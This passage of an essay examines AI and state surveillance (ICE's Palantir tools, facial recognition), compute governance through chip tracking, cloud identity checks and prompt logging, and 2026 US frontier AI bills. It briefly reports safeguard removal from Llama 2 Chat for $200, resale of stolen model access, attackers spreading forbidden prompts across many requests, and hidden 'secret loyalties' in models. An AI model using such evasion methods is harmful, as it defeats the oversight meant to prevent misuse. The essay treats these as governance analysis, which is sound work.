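Much of this surveillance was legal before modern AI, but it took a lot of work. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones, because following someone for weeks was difficult and expensive. AI removes much of the practical protection that remains. The civil-liberties coalition warned that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile Americans' data, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless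 Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*.

The clearest American example is ImmigrationOS, a system Palantir built for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which Jacobs describes in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*. It combines immigration and criminal files with records ICE obtains elsewhere, including driving licences, utility accounts, number-plate readings and phone locations from advertising companies. The software matches records that belong to the same person, even when names or addresses differ, and then ranks leads for officers. An investigator could do this by hand for one suspect but could hardly do it for a whole city.

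Another Palantir tool, ELITE, maps possible targets so officers can see which neighbourhoods contain the most. Each target has a dossier and a score for how likely the address is to be right. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE and let new employees use restricted information in the app before they had passed background checks. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) found more than 200 uses of AI in the January inventory of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, up almost 40% from six months earlier.

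The agency's facial-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, has also been used on citizens. In January 2026, masked agents stopped Luis Martinez's car in a suburb of Minneapolis and scanned his face with a phone held close to it, according to The Independent's *ICE ramping up surveillance with face scans and data tracking*. The scan found no match, and the agents let Martinez, an American citizen, go only after he showed them the passport he had started carrying for fear of such an encounter. In another case, the app misidentified a woman twice during a raid.

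Three advocacy groups report that officers have used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times, and that ICE officials treated a match as a definitive finding about citizenship even when a birth certificate contradicted it (summarised in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*). The Department of Homeland Security told the Associated Press that its technology helps it arrest gang members, child sex offenders and murderers, and that it respects civil liberties, but declined to describe its methods.

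AI mainly helped ICE agents find and identify people more quickly, and it has not replaced the agency's staff. ICE was recruiting, and large numbers of agents carried out the operation in Minnesota. Unlike the Chinese police departments that hired fewer officers, ICE still relied on many agents, who could refuse orders. But the agents were not a very reliable check on their superiors. In January a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases.

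Nobody has measured whether these American systems reduce protest, so the evidence on them is weaker than Beraja's in that respect. Mother Jones reports that ICE agents collected biometric data from activists, which could frighten people away from demonstrations or bring more of them out.

### AI in citizens' hands

Citizens can use the same technology to watch officials. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers began building Rosie, a program that looks for suspicious expense claims by members of the lower house of Congress. Rosie later posted its findings on Twitter so that anyone could ask the politician for an explanation. In 2023 reporters at The New York Times trained software to search satellite images of southern Gaza for bomb craters. They then checked the results themselves and showed that Israel had dropped 2,000-pound bombs in an area where it had told civilians to go for safety.

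Liu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring how far models will help. The American models refused no request set in a foreign democracy, including requests for help organising protests against the government. A small group without money can now get help with planning, translation and leaflets that it would once have had to pay for or do without, though the experiment does not show that campaigns using AI succeed more often.

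How much AI helps citizens depends heavily on what information they can see. Rosie works because Brazil publishes its politicians' expenses, and the crater search needed satellite images that a private company would sell. AI could not have let a journalist read the surveillance court's March ruling. Officials can combine public records with secret ones and order arrests, so even with equal access to AI, citizens would still have far less power than the state.

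### From limits on the state to limits on companies

The evidence supports Ball, Londoño and others who want to limit what the government does with AI. Face recognition appears to have weakened protest in China. In the United States, officials already use AI on citizens under laws that Congress wrote for more laborious methods, and they have missed legal deadlines for telling the public about some of these uses. Warrant rules, a ban on buying data and European-style bans on certain state uses directly address the government's use of AI.

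The risk that AI makes tyranny easier justifies restricting AI companies only if the restriction would leave a would-be tyrant with less useful AI without taking even more away from the people who could resist, and that varies from one restriction to another.

The case for government restrictions is most convincing for secret loyalties in AI models. A company that wanted to hide one would not report it, and its customers could not easily find it, so someone outside the company needs the right to inspect the model. Such an audit does not keep the model from the public, and it can also protect the government from an ambitious executive. Limits on exporting surveillance software might also be justified, because they would deny tools to foreign police forces without taking anything from those countries' citizens.

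The premise is a much weaker argument for rules that hold back frontier models in general. The facial-recognition software in Beraja's study was not a frontier model, and most of what ImmigrationOS does is match records, so a licensing requirement for the largest models would have stopped neither. If a government delays a model's public release but uses the model in the meantime, it creates some of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The June executive order moves towards this by allowing up to 30 days of early access, though that is probably too short to plan a takeover. China's registration system shows a more immediate problem. It restricts companies heavily and strengthens the state, because the regulator can require models to refuse requests from the people most likely to organise against the state.

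Supporters of frontier rules can argue that a pandemic or a crippling cyberattack would help a future tyrant more than giving officials a month of early access to models. This is Bostrom's argument about catastrophe, and the evidence from the Chinese contracts and ICE databases can't settle it. But given that evidence of surveillance, supporters should be more careful about which officials see the models first and what else they may do with them.

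## What enforcement would require of ordinary users

A government that restricts AI to protect people from surveillance may have to watch people to enforce the restriction. How many it must watch depends mainly on how many can break the rule. If only a handful of companies can train a dangerous model, officials can inspect those companies, but if anyone with a gaming computer can do it, officials would have to inspect homes or accept that some people will break the rule without being caught.

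*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how governments could control AI through chips. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that few factories can make. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which controls, if any, are desirable. They warn that governments could use such controls to restrict civil liberties, and that the controls could help authoritarian rulers stay in power.

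### Developers and large training runs

The lightest rules put duties on a few developers. Regulators or auditors receive safety plans, test results and incident reports, which need not include anything about a particular user. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a current example, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would set federal minimum safeguards for powerful models. Officials could leak trade secrets or use an inspection to punish a company. Such rules also miss foreign developers and anyone the regulator doesn't know about.

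To find unknown developers, a government can require both developers and the cloud companies that rent chips to them to report every very large training run. The regulator then has a record of who used how much computing power, and where. Biden's 2023 order set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues thought that much computing power would cost at least $100 million to buy from a cloud provider. No individual, university laboratory or start-up was likely to spend that much. They also estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022, so a rule confined to them would affect very few computers.

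Spies would still value the records, which would show each company's progress and how much a rival would need to spend to catch up. An employee who left the regulator for a competitor could take that knowledge along. Reporting also misses small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Biden's order therefore used a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences.

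A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The US government could learn about many of the largest training runs from these five US companies, but it could also press them to cut off a customer it disliked. Monitoring only the leading AI labs would be simpler but less thorough, since Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI computing power probably does not go to them.

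### Identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud company's report is of little use if the company doesn't know who its customer is. Banks already have to identify their customers under "know your customer" rules. Sastry and colleagues think a similar rule for cloud companies would barely affect consumers' privacy if it covered only direct buyers of very large amounts of computing power. The companies could pick out those buyers from billing records they already keep.

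American export rules now require such checks abroad. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires recipients of certain AI chips in China to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The November rule on overseas data centres requires operators to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Its licence requirement starts at roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

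Checks on individuals are more intrusive. The German cloud company Hetzner has arranged for customers to submit a government ID and a selfie, which the Lithuanian firm iDenfy analyses, according to The Paypers' *Hetzner integrates iDenfy KYC for cloud onboarding verification*. Hetzner's aim is to prevent fraud, but a government could require the same procedure for AI. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for an ID and, in some cases, a selfie.

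A rule aimed only at foreigners can also force everyone to show identification. If Anthropic had tried to keep serving Americans under the June order against Fable 5, it would have had to ask every user for identification.

Whoever stores these documents has a file that links people's faces and names to the services they use, and a government could demand that file or thieves could steal it. Bulatov's *Your regulation-compliant KYC is not enough to protect customer data* cites a security incident at the French agency that issues official documents, which reportedly affected up to 10 million accounts. The risk is real, although Bulatov works for a company in the identity-checking business and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

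Criminals can get around an identity check by using someone else's account. *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations* (Juma, 2026) describes research by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant on underground services that pool stolen cloud credentials and resell access to language models. The account holder has passed the check and may learn of the theft only when the bill arrives.

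### Tracking advanced chips

People who own their chips do not need a cloud account. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an advanced AI chip. Officials could see who had enough chips for a large training run and investigate when chips went missing. They could also learn which chips a small company or a hobbyist owned, unless the law exempted small purchases.

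Congress is interested in tracking exported chips mainly because of smuggling. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Verification could rely on inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

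Of these methods, timing a signal is the hardest to evade. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light does in the fibre.

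The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said in November that servers with Nvidia chips reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would take at least 37 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, and that delay could reveal that the chip had left Malaysia.

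The industry has sent mixed messages about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor and former physicist, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

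On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify their chips' locations for government audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself.

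The Chip Security Act may soon become law. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, says that location signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible for chips in large data centres, because a building's address reveals little about the people who use its computers. For the same reason, tracking cannot show what anyone is computing. The act would not affect Chinese-made chips, and a smuggler could keep a chip offline, although the missing signal might prompt an inspection.

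A remote off switch would be much more dangerous. The act would not let officials disable a chip, and an earlier draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

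Sastry and colleagues describe a chip with a digital certificate that the regulator would renew from time to time. The chip would slow down or stop when the certificate expired. An official who controlled the renewals could cut off an opposition newspaper's cloud provider without sending police. A hacker who gained the same control could shut down whole data centres. Requiring several independent parties to approve a large training run would make abuse by one official harder, but each party could then block legitimate research.

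### Logging what users ask

To see whether someone is asking a model for help with a cyberattack, companies can search the prompts and answers, since chip locations and customers' names do not show this. Those conversations may also contain a user's medical questions, legal troubles or plans for a protest.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days. This made no difference to people with ordinary Claude accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The policy ended an exemption for organisations with "zero data retention", under which the company had deleted the data immediately.

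Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that checking each request separately misses some attacks. Someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, or spread an espionage campaign over many requests that look harmless. The company says its staff cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated warning, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

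The legal exception is the most worrying part for anyone who fears state power. Anthropic introduced this policy itself, but once a company holds the records, a court can order it to preserve them or hand them over. A legislature could also extend the retention period from 30 days to five years. Deleting data immediately protects users better than a promise about who may read it, because the company can't hand over records it has deleted.

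After customers in regulated industries objected, both leading American developers offered them more privacy. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for misuse across several conversations. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a warning, not the text that caused it. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a way for companies to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still analyse the data, but the warnings go to the customer's staff. This protects a bank's secrets well, but if the bank's managers were behind the misuse, they would be reviewing warnings about their own conduct.

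The new system is still reaching customers in phases. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some of them can use Fable without any retention in the meantime. These arrangements are for businesses and other organisations. Someone who asks Claude about a medical problem from a personal account has no comparable option, despite having far less power to protect themselves than a bank does.

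Logs can expose some stolen accounts that identity checks miss, because a thief usually behaves differently from the real customer. They are less useful against an attacker who splits the work among several companies, and no company has logs of what someone does with a private copy of an open model.

### Downloaded weights and private computers

Officials could try to prevent private copies by removing dangerous weights from download sites. Tech Policy Press argues that a ban on these weights would be enforceable because people would have to get the files from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The sites would delete the files and might have to record who had downloaded them. Cloud companies would have to search customers' storage for forbidden models.

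Enforcers could search for banned models by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint. The search would also miss foreign websites, file-sharing networks and copies that people already run themselves. *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, published by Open Source For You, reports that US officials acknowledge they cannot realistically block these. A ban would still make the largest models hard to use, since few people have the hardware to run them. But a government with a secret list of forbidden files could add a model because it disliked the model's politics, and download records would identify the people who had downloaded it.

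Finding a small model on a laptop requires searching the laptop. Police could seize computers after a tip, or a law could require manufacturers to install scanning software on every device. A partial precedent is the software Apple announced in 2021, which would have checked photos on iPhones against a list of known child abuse images before the owner uploaded them to Apple's cloud service. Apple abandoned the plan after critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list.

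A search for AI models would be at least as easy to extend. The police or the software's maker could have access to everything on the machine and look for banned books as well as banned weights. Someone with an encrypted drive or a computer that never goes online might still escape detection. The tags Bostrom imagines, which would record people at all times, are meant for a world where gaps like these could be fatal. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a home computer, so routine inspections would probably be unconstitutional. None of the American proposals above goes this far.

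### Proving compliance without revealing much

Some techniques could show an inspector whether a company had obeyed a rule without revealing much else. Sastry and colleagues describe several:

- **Traffic patterns.** A data centre that serves customers exchanges data with the internet constantly, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. An inspector might tell the two apart without reading any of the data.
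- **Signed records.** Chips could keep a cryptographic log of their work that the owner cannot easily fake. With a related method, "proof-of-learning", a developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and a checker repeats a few steps to see whether the results match.
- **Yes-or-no answers.** A sealed system could examine a training run and report only whether it complied. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar "information barriers" to confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design.

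These techniques are at very different stages of development. By September 2025, developers had demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI was testing its private monitoring with early customers in August 2026. Proving what happened inside a training run is harder. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues called many of the methods "nascent" and remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". A legislature that relied on these methods before they worked would probably end up sending ordinary inspectors, who would see much more than the methods would reveal.

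Even a perfect yes-or-no system would not limit what a government could ask. Officials could use it to check whether a model helps people make viruses or organise a strike. Privacy technology can't stop censorship, though it can hide the rest of a person's data from the censor.

### When training gets cheaper

Supporters of data-centre controls can rightly reply that governments can regulate today's largest training runs without mass surveillance if they limit the controls to a few very large sites. But every year better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and better chips reduce the price of that power. Sastry and colleagues describe both trends but do not give a yearly rate.

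To see the effect, suppose that a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train today, and that training becomes three times as efficient each year. After *t* years the same model costs

$100 million ÷ 3ᵗ

Suppose also that the price of renting an advanced chip for a year stays at $50,000, which is close to the price Sastry and colleagues assumed.

| Years from now | Cost of the same model | Chips needed for a year | What officials would have to watch |
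|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 2,000 | A few developers and cloud companies |
| 2 | $11 million | 222 | Medium-sized cloud customers |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 25 | Small companies and small owners of chips |
| 7 | $46,000 | 1 | Individual machines |

After one year the model needs about 667 chips, fewer than the 750 or so at which the November rule begins to apply. A regulator could keep lowering its threshold, but each reduction would cover more people who have nothing to do with the danger. The time until a single chip is enough depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. It would be 11 years if efficiency doubled each year and a little over four if it rose sixfold.

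Open models could greatly shorten this period. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody else has to pay to train the model, and open models usually trail closed ones by less than a year. Removing the safeguards may cost very little. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed them from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Linking many gaming computers to train a large model was not feasible when they wrote, but they knew of no fundamental obstacle to it.

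Data-centre limits could work for much longer on the strongest models of the day. The cost of matching existing abilities falls, but developers keep spending more to reach new ones, and as long as that continues, only a few organisations will be able to afford to train the strongest models. The limits therefore suit a government that worries about one company pulling far ahead, or about a secret loyalty in the most capable model. If the government worries about a fixed ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pandemic virus, the limits only delay its spread. In the example above, the cost of training falls to $1 million after about four years.

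Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from these controls and periodically reviewing which technologies they cover. Once a small computer is enough to do serious harm, a government can't keep that exemption and still enforce its rule. Sastry and colleagues suggest preparing for this by using the largest data centres to develop defences, such as better cybersecurity and biosecurity, before small computers become that capable. If Amodei is right that a defence against an engineered virus could take years to build, that work would have to start well before anyone can train a dangerous model on a single chip.

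## How much power a law should give, and who could check it

Most of the AI safety laws that American politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would apply only to the largest developers, so officials could enforce them without watching ordinary users. The proposals differ much more on what an official must show before stopping a model, and how soon a judge can review the decision. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

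### The main proposals

The leading safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, called it the most promising legislative proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks. Several safety advocates prefer it to a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers and that Politico published on 16 October. Anthropic says its draft puts the ideas in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June with Amodei's essay, into legal language. Sanders and Casar would go furthest, by permanently banning superintelligence.

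| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | Sanders and Casar's bill | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | Missing or poor safety reports or evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Any superintelligence; any deployment of advanced AI | An imminent risk of the same size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
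| Who tests | The developer and an outside evaluator | The developer and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | A new federal agency reviews models | The developer and a registered evaluator |
| Who can block a release | An agency, or a court at its request | The secretary of commerce | The new agency | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What must be proved, and to whom | One of four listed violations, to the agency or a court | "Adequate evidence" of the risk, at a hearing the secretary runs | The developer must win the agency's approval | The risk, and that no alternative would avert it, to the judge |
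| Appeal | Fast court review | A federal court, once the order is final | Ordinary court review, unless the law limits it | Ordinary appeal from the judge's order |
| Protection against favouritism | The same standard for equally capable models | Written reasons, notice to Congress, limits on using other federal powers | An expert advisory board; the constitutional ban on retaliation | A judge decides; other agencies may not suspend models |
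| Status in early December | A company proposal | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Unveiled on 23 September; faces long odds | Not introduced; Anthropic plans changes |

OpenAI published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's. The evaluator in OpenAI's framework cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), so the framework does not raise the same questions about proof and appeal as Anthropic's. The institute also found that most of what OpenAI's system needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

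### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

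The power to block is separate, and Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out how the secretary of commerce would use it:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
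3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The secretary has the burden of proof and must show the developer all the information behind the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written facts and reasons, that lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

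A company that defies an order can owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one can go to prison for up to 10 years.

If this had been the law in June, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic the basis for his order and the conditions for lifting it, describe any fix that could remove the danger, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. These requirements would have addressed much of Londoño's complaint about unexplained decisions.

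Anthropic would still have struggled to get before a judge. No court may review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days, so the whole episode could have ended before a judge was allowed to consider whether the evidence justified the order. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court may never consider that question. The exception covers claims that Section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It may not cover a company's claim that a particular order punishes its speech.

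The hearing does not fully make up for the wait for a judge, because the secretary who issued the order also decides whether the evidence supports it. Making that wait much shorter would be the most useful change to the bill for anyone worried about abuse.

The Act does address the problem of older powers remaining available after Congress passes a new law. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. A restriction imposed for that reason under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But Lutnick's June letter cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. An official who gave those reasons again could argue that Section 8 does not apply, and the developer would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

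The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The bill would therefore give officials a way to stop a company's dangerous model without giving citizens a new way to stop government surveillance.

Officials may raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so the Act would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained with fewer than the threshold within a year. Anthropic's framework starts at 10²⁵ operations and suggests eventually using a threshold based on models' abilities.

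### Anthropic's framework and its bill

Anthropic's June framework offers legislators a set of options. An agency could act if:

- a developer had not completed its required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

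The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit makes political pretexts harder to invent, but it also makes much depend on an evaluator whom the developer has usually chosen and paid. Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

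The October draft is narrower. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Companies could pay evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result. Even after finding an imminent danger, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to shut down a model, and no other department or official could suspend one, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

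That last rule may not fully protect against another evening like 12 June. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as writing that the power to block a model "doesn't replace" export controls or the government's other national security authorities. If he is right about how a court would read the draft, officials who expected to lose before a judge could send another export-control letter instead.

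### Twenty years in prison

Under Sanders and Casar's bill, developers would need approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to deploy an advanced system after the bill's pause ended. The department would monitor these systems for dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). A company that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

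With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Frontier models already outperform most people at many mental tasks, so a prosecutor might say that a model met the definition when its developer sincerely believed it did not. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. A list of tests and scores would better protect the law from being struck down and engineers from going to prison over an honest mistake.

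Supporters can reply that a precise definition written in 2026 might miss the system that matters. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control and wants an agreement with China like the one Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

### When a power to block is worth having

A simple decision rule shows what separates these proposals. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Blocking a model is worthwhile when

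*p* × *H* > *D*

where *p* is the chance of a disaster that blocking would prevent, *H* is the harm of the disaster and *D* is the cost of delay. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100 and the harm is $100 billion. The expected harm is then $1 billion. If delay would cost $0.3 billion in lost sales and research, officials should block the model.

A legislature has a harder decision, because officials may misuse the power it gives them. Granting the power is worthwhile when

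*p* × *H* > *D* + *a* × *M*

where *a* is the chance of abuse and *M* is the harm that abuse would do. If there is a 10% chance that officials would use the power to punish a critic, and this would do $10 billion of harm by ruining one company and frightening others, the expected cost of abuse is $1 billion. The two costs add up to $1.3 billion, which is more than the benefit, so the legislature should refuse.

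Safeguards change these terms, but they also make the power less effective:

| Form of the power (amounts in billions of dollars) | Disaster harm avoided | Cost of delay | Expected cost of abuse | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1.00 | 0.30 | 10% × 10 = 1.00 | −0.30 |
| Judicial review before blocking | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% × 10 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Narrow trigger | 0.70 | 0.20 | 5% × 10 = 0.50 | 0.00 |
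| Orders that expire | 0.95 | 0.20 | 10% × 4 = 0.40 | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.5% × 4 = 0.06 | 0.41 |

Judicial review makes abuse less likely, but a judge may act too late or wrongly refuse. A narrow trigger removes many pretexts and spares harmless models from delay, but it also leaves out some real dangers. An expiry date limits how long an abusive or mistaken order can last, though it does not make officials more honest.

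The result depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, the power is worth about $99 billion without safeguards and only about $60 billion with all three. Someone who expects a disaster of that size has good reason to resist anything that slows the government down. But if abuse could do $1 trillion of harm, because it might help a government stay in office permanently, the power again does slightly more harm than good without safeguards and is worth about $54 billion with them. Bostrom and Caplan disagree about a similar comparison.

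The rule does not cover threats. Kessler and Michael let companies know what might happen to them without issuing a second order, so a power can do harm even in years when nobody uses it. A narrow trigger protects against threats better than an expiry date, because a company can ignore a threat that the law plainly would not support.

The rule also compares each power with no power at all, but Congress does not face that choice. Export controls, which have few of these safeguards, already let officials block a model. In the example, replacing the power in the first row with the one in the last row gains $0.71 billion.

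### Too weak or too strong

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks Anthropic's draft bill would leave Americans less protected from catastrophe than existing law does. He objects that the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the disaster, and that the judge would have to consider harm to the developer but not harm to the public. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects Calvin's comments and similar ones from other safety advocates. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, complained that Anthropic was offering in October a proposal it had devised in June, before that summer's AI hacking incidents.

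Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that under the bill, the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that made fraud easier. Cimino answered that the threshold comes from California law and does not excuse companies from liability for smaller harms, but he agreed it was time to reconsider the threshold. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures for deaths and damage but covers more kinds of harm.

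Mowshowitz wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He thinks officials already have that power in practice, as Anthropic discovered in June, and that a formal power open to quick challenge in court would be much better. He suspects Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. The company has an obvious interest in making itself hard to shut down, but its experience with Lutnick and Hegseth also gives it an honest reason to want a judge involved.

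The opposite criticism is that no official should have any power to block. Thierer and Lukianoff would see even Anthropic's draft as a step towards licensing, and Pool's guidelines forbid prior restraint however careful the procedure is. Critics can also point out that thresholds change. Cimino is already reconsidering the draft's threshold, a few months after Anthropic proposed giving the government this power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wants a stronger bill than Anthropic's but accepts part of the worry. He thinks a president who dislikes a particular company could abuse rulemaking and emergency shutdowns more easily than the other powers, so someone who distrusts the executive might sensibly weaken those two.

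Bullock also objects that Anthropic's draft doesn't have the government license auditors, so they might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. This should concern both sides. Licensing auditors restricts speech and invention much less than licensing models does, and it would give a judge better evidence, whether the judge blocked a model or protected its developer.

Judges can issue emergency orders within hours when the law lets them act on limited evidence, so going to court first need not cause much delay. The larger obstacle in Anthropic's draft is its demanding standard of proof. Anthropic's framework contains a better compromise than either bill. The government could act immediately in an emergency, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Commerce could then respond to a credible warning on a Friday evening, but would have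 to defend its decision soon afterwards. This would not satisfy Thierer, but current law already lets officials issue such an order without having to defend it.

### Fifty regulators or one

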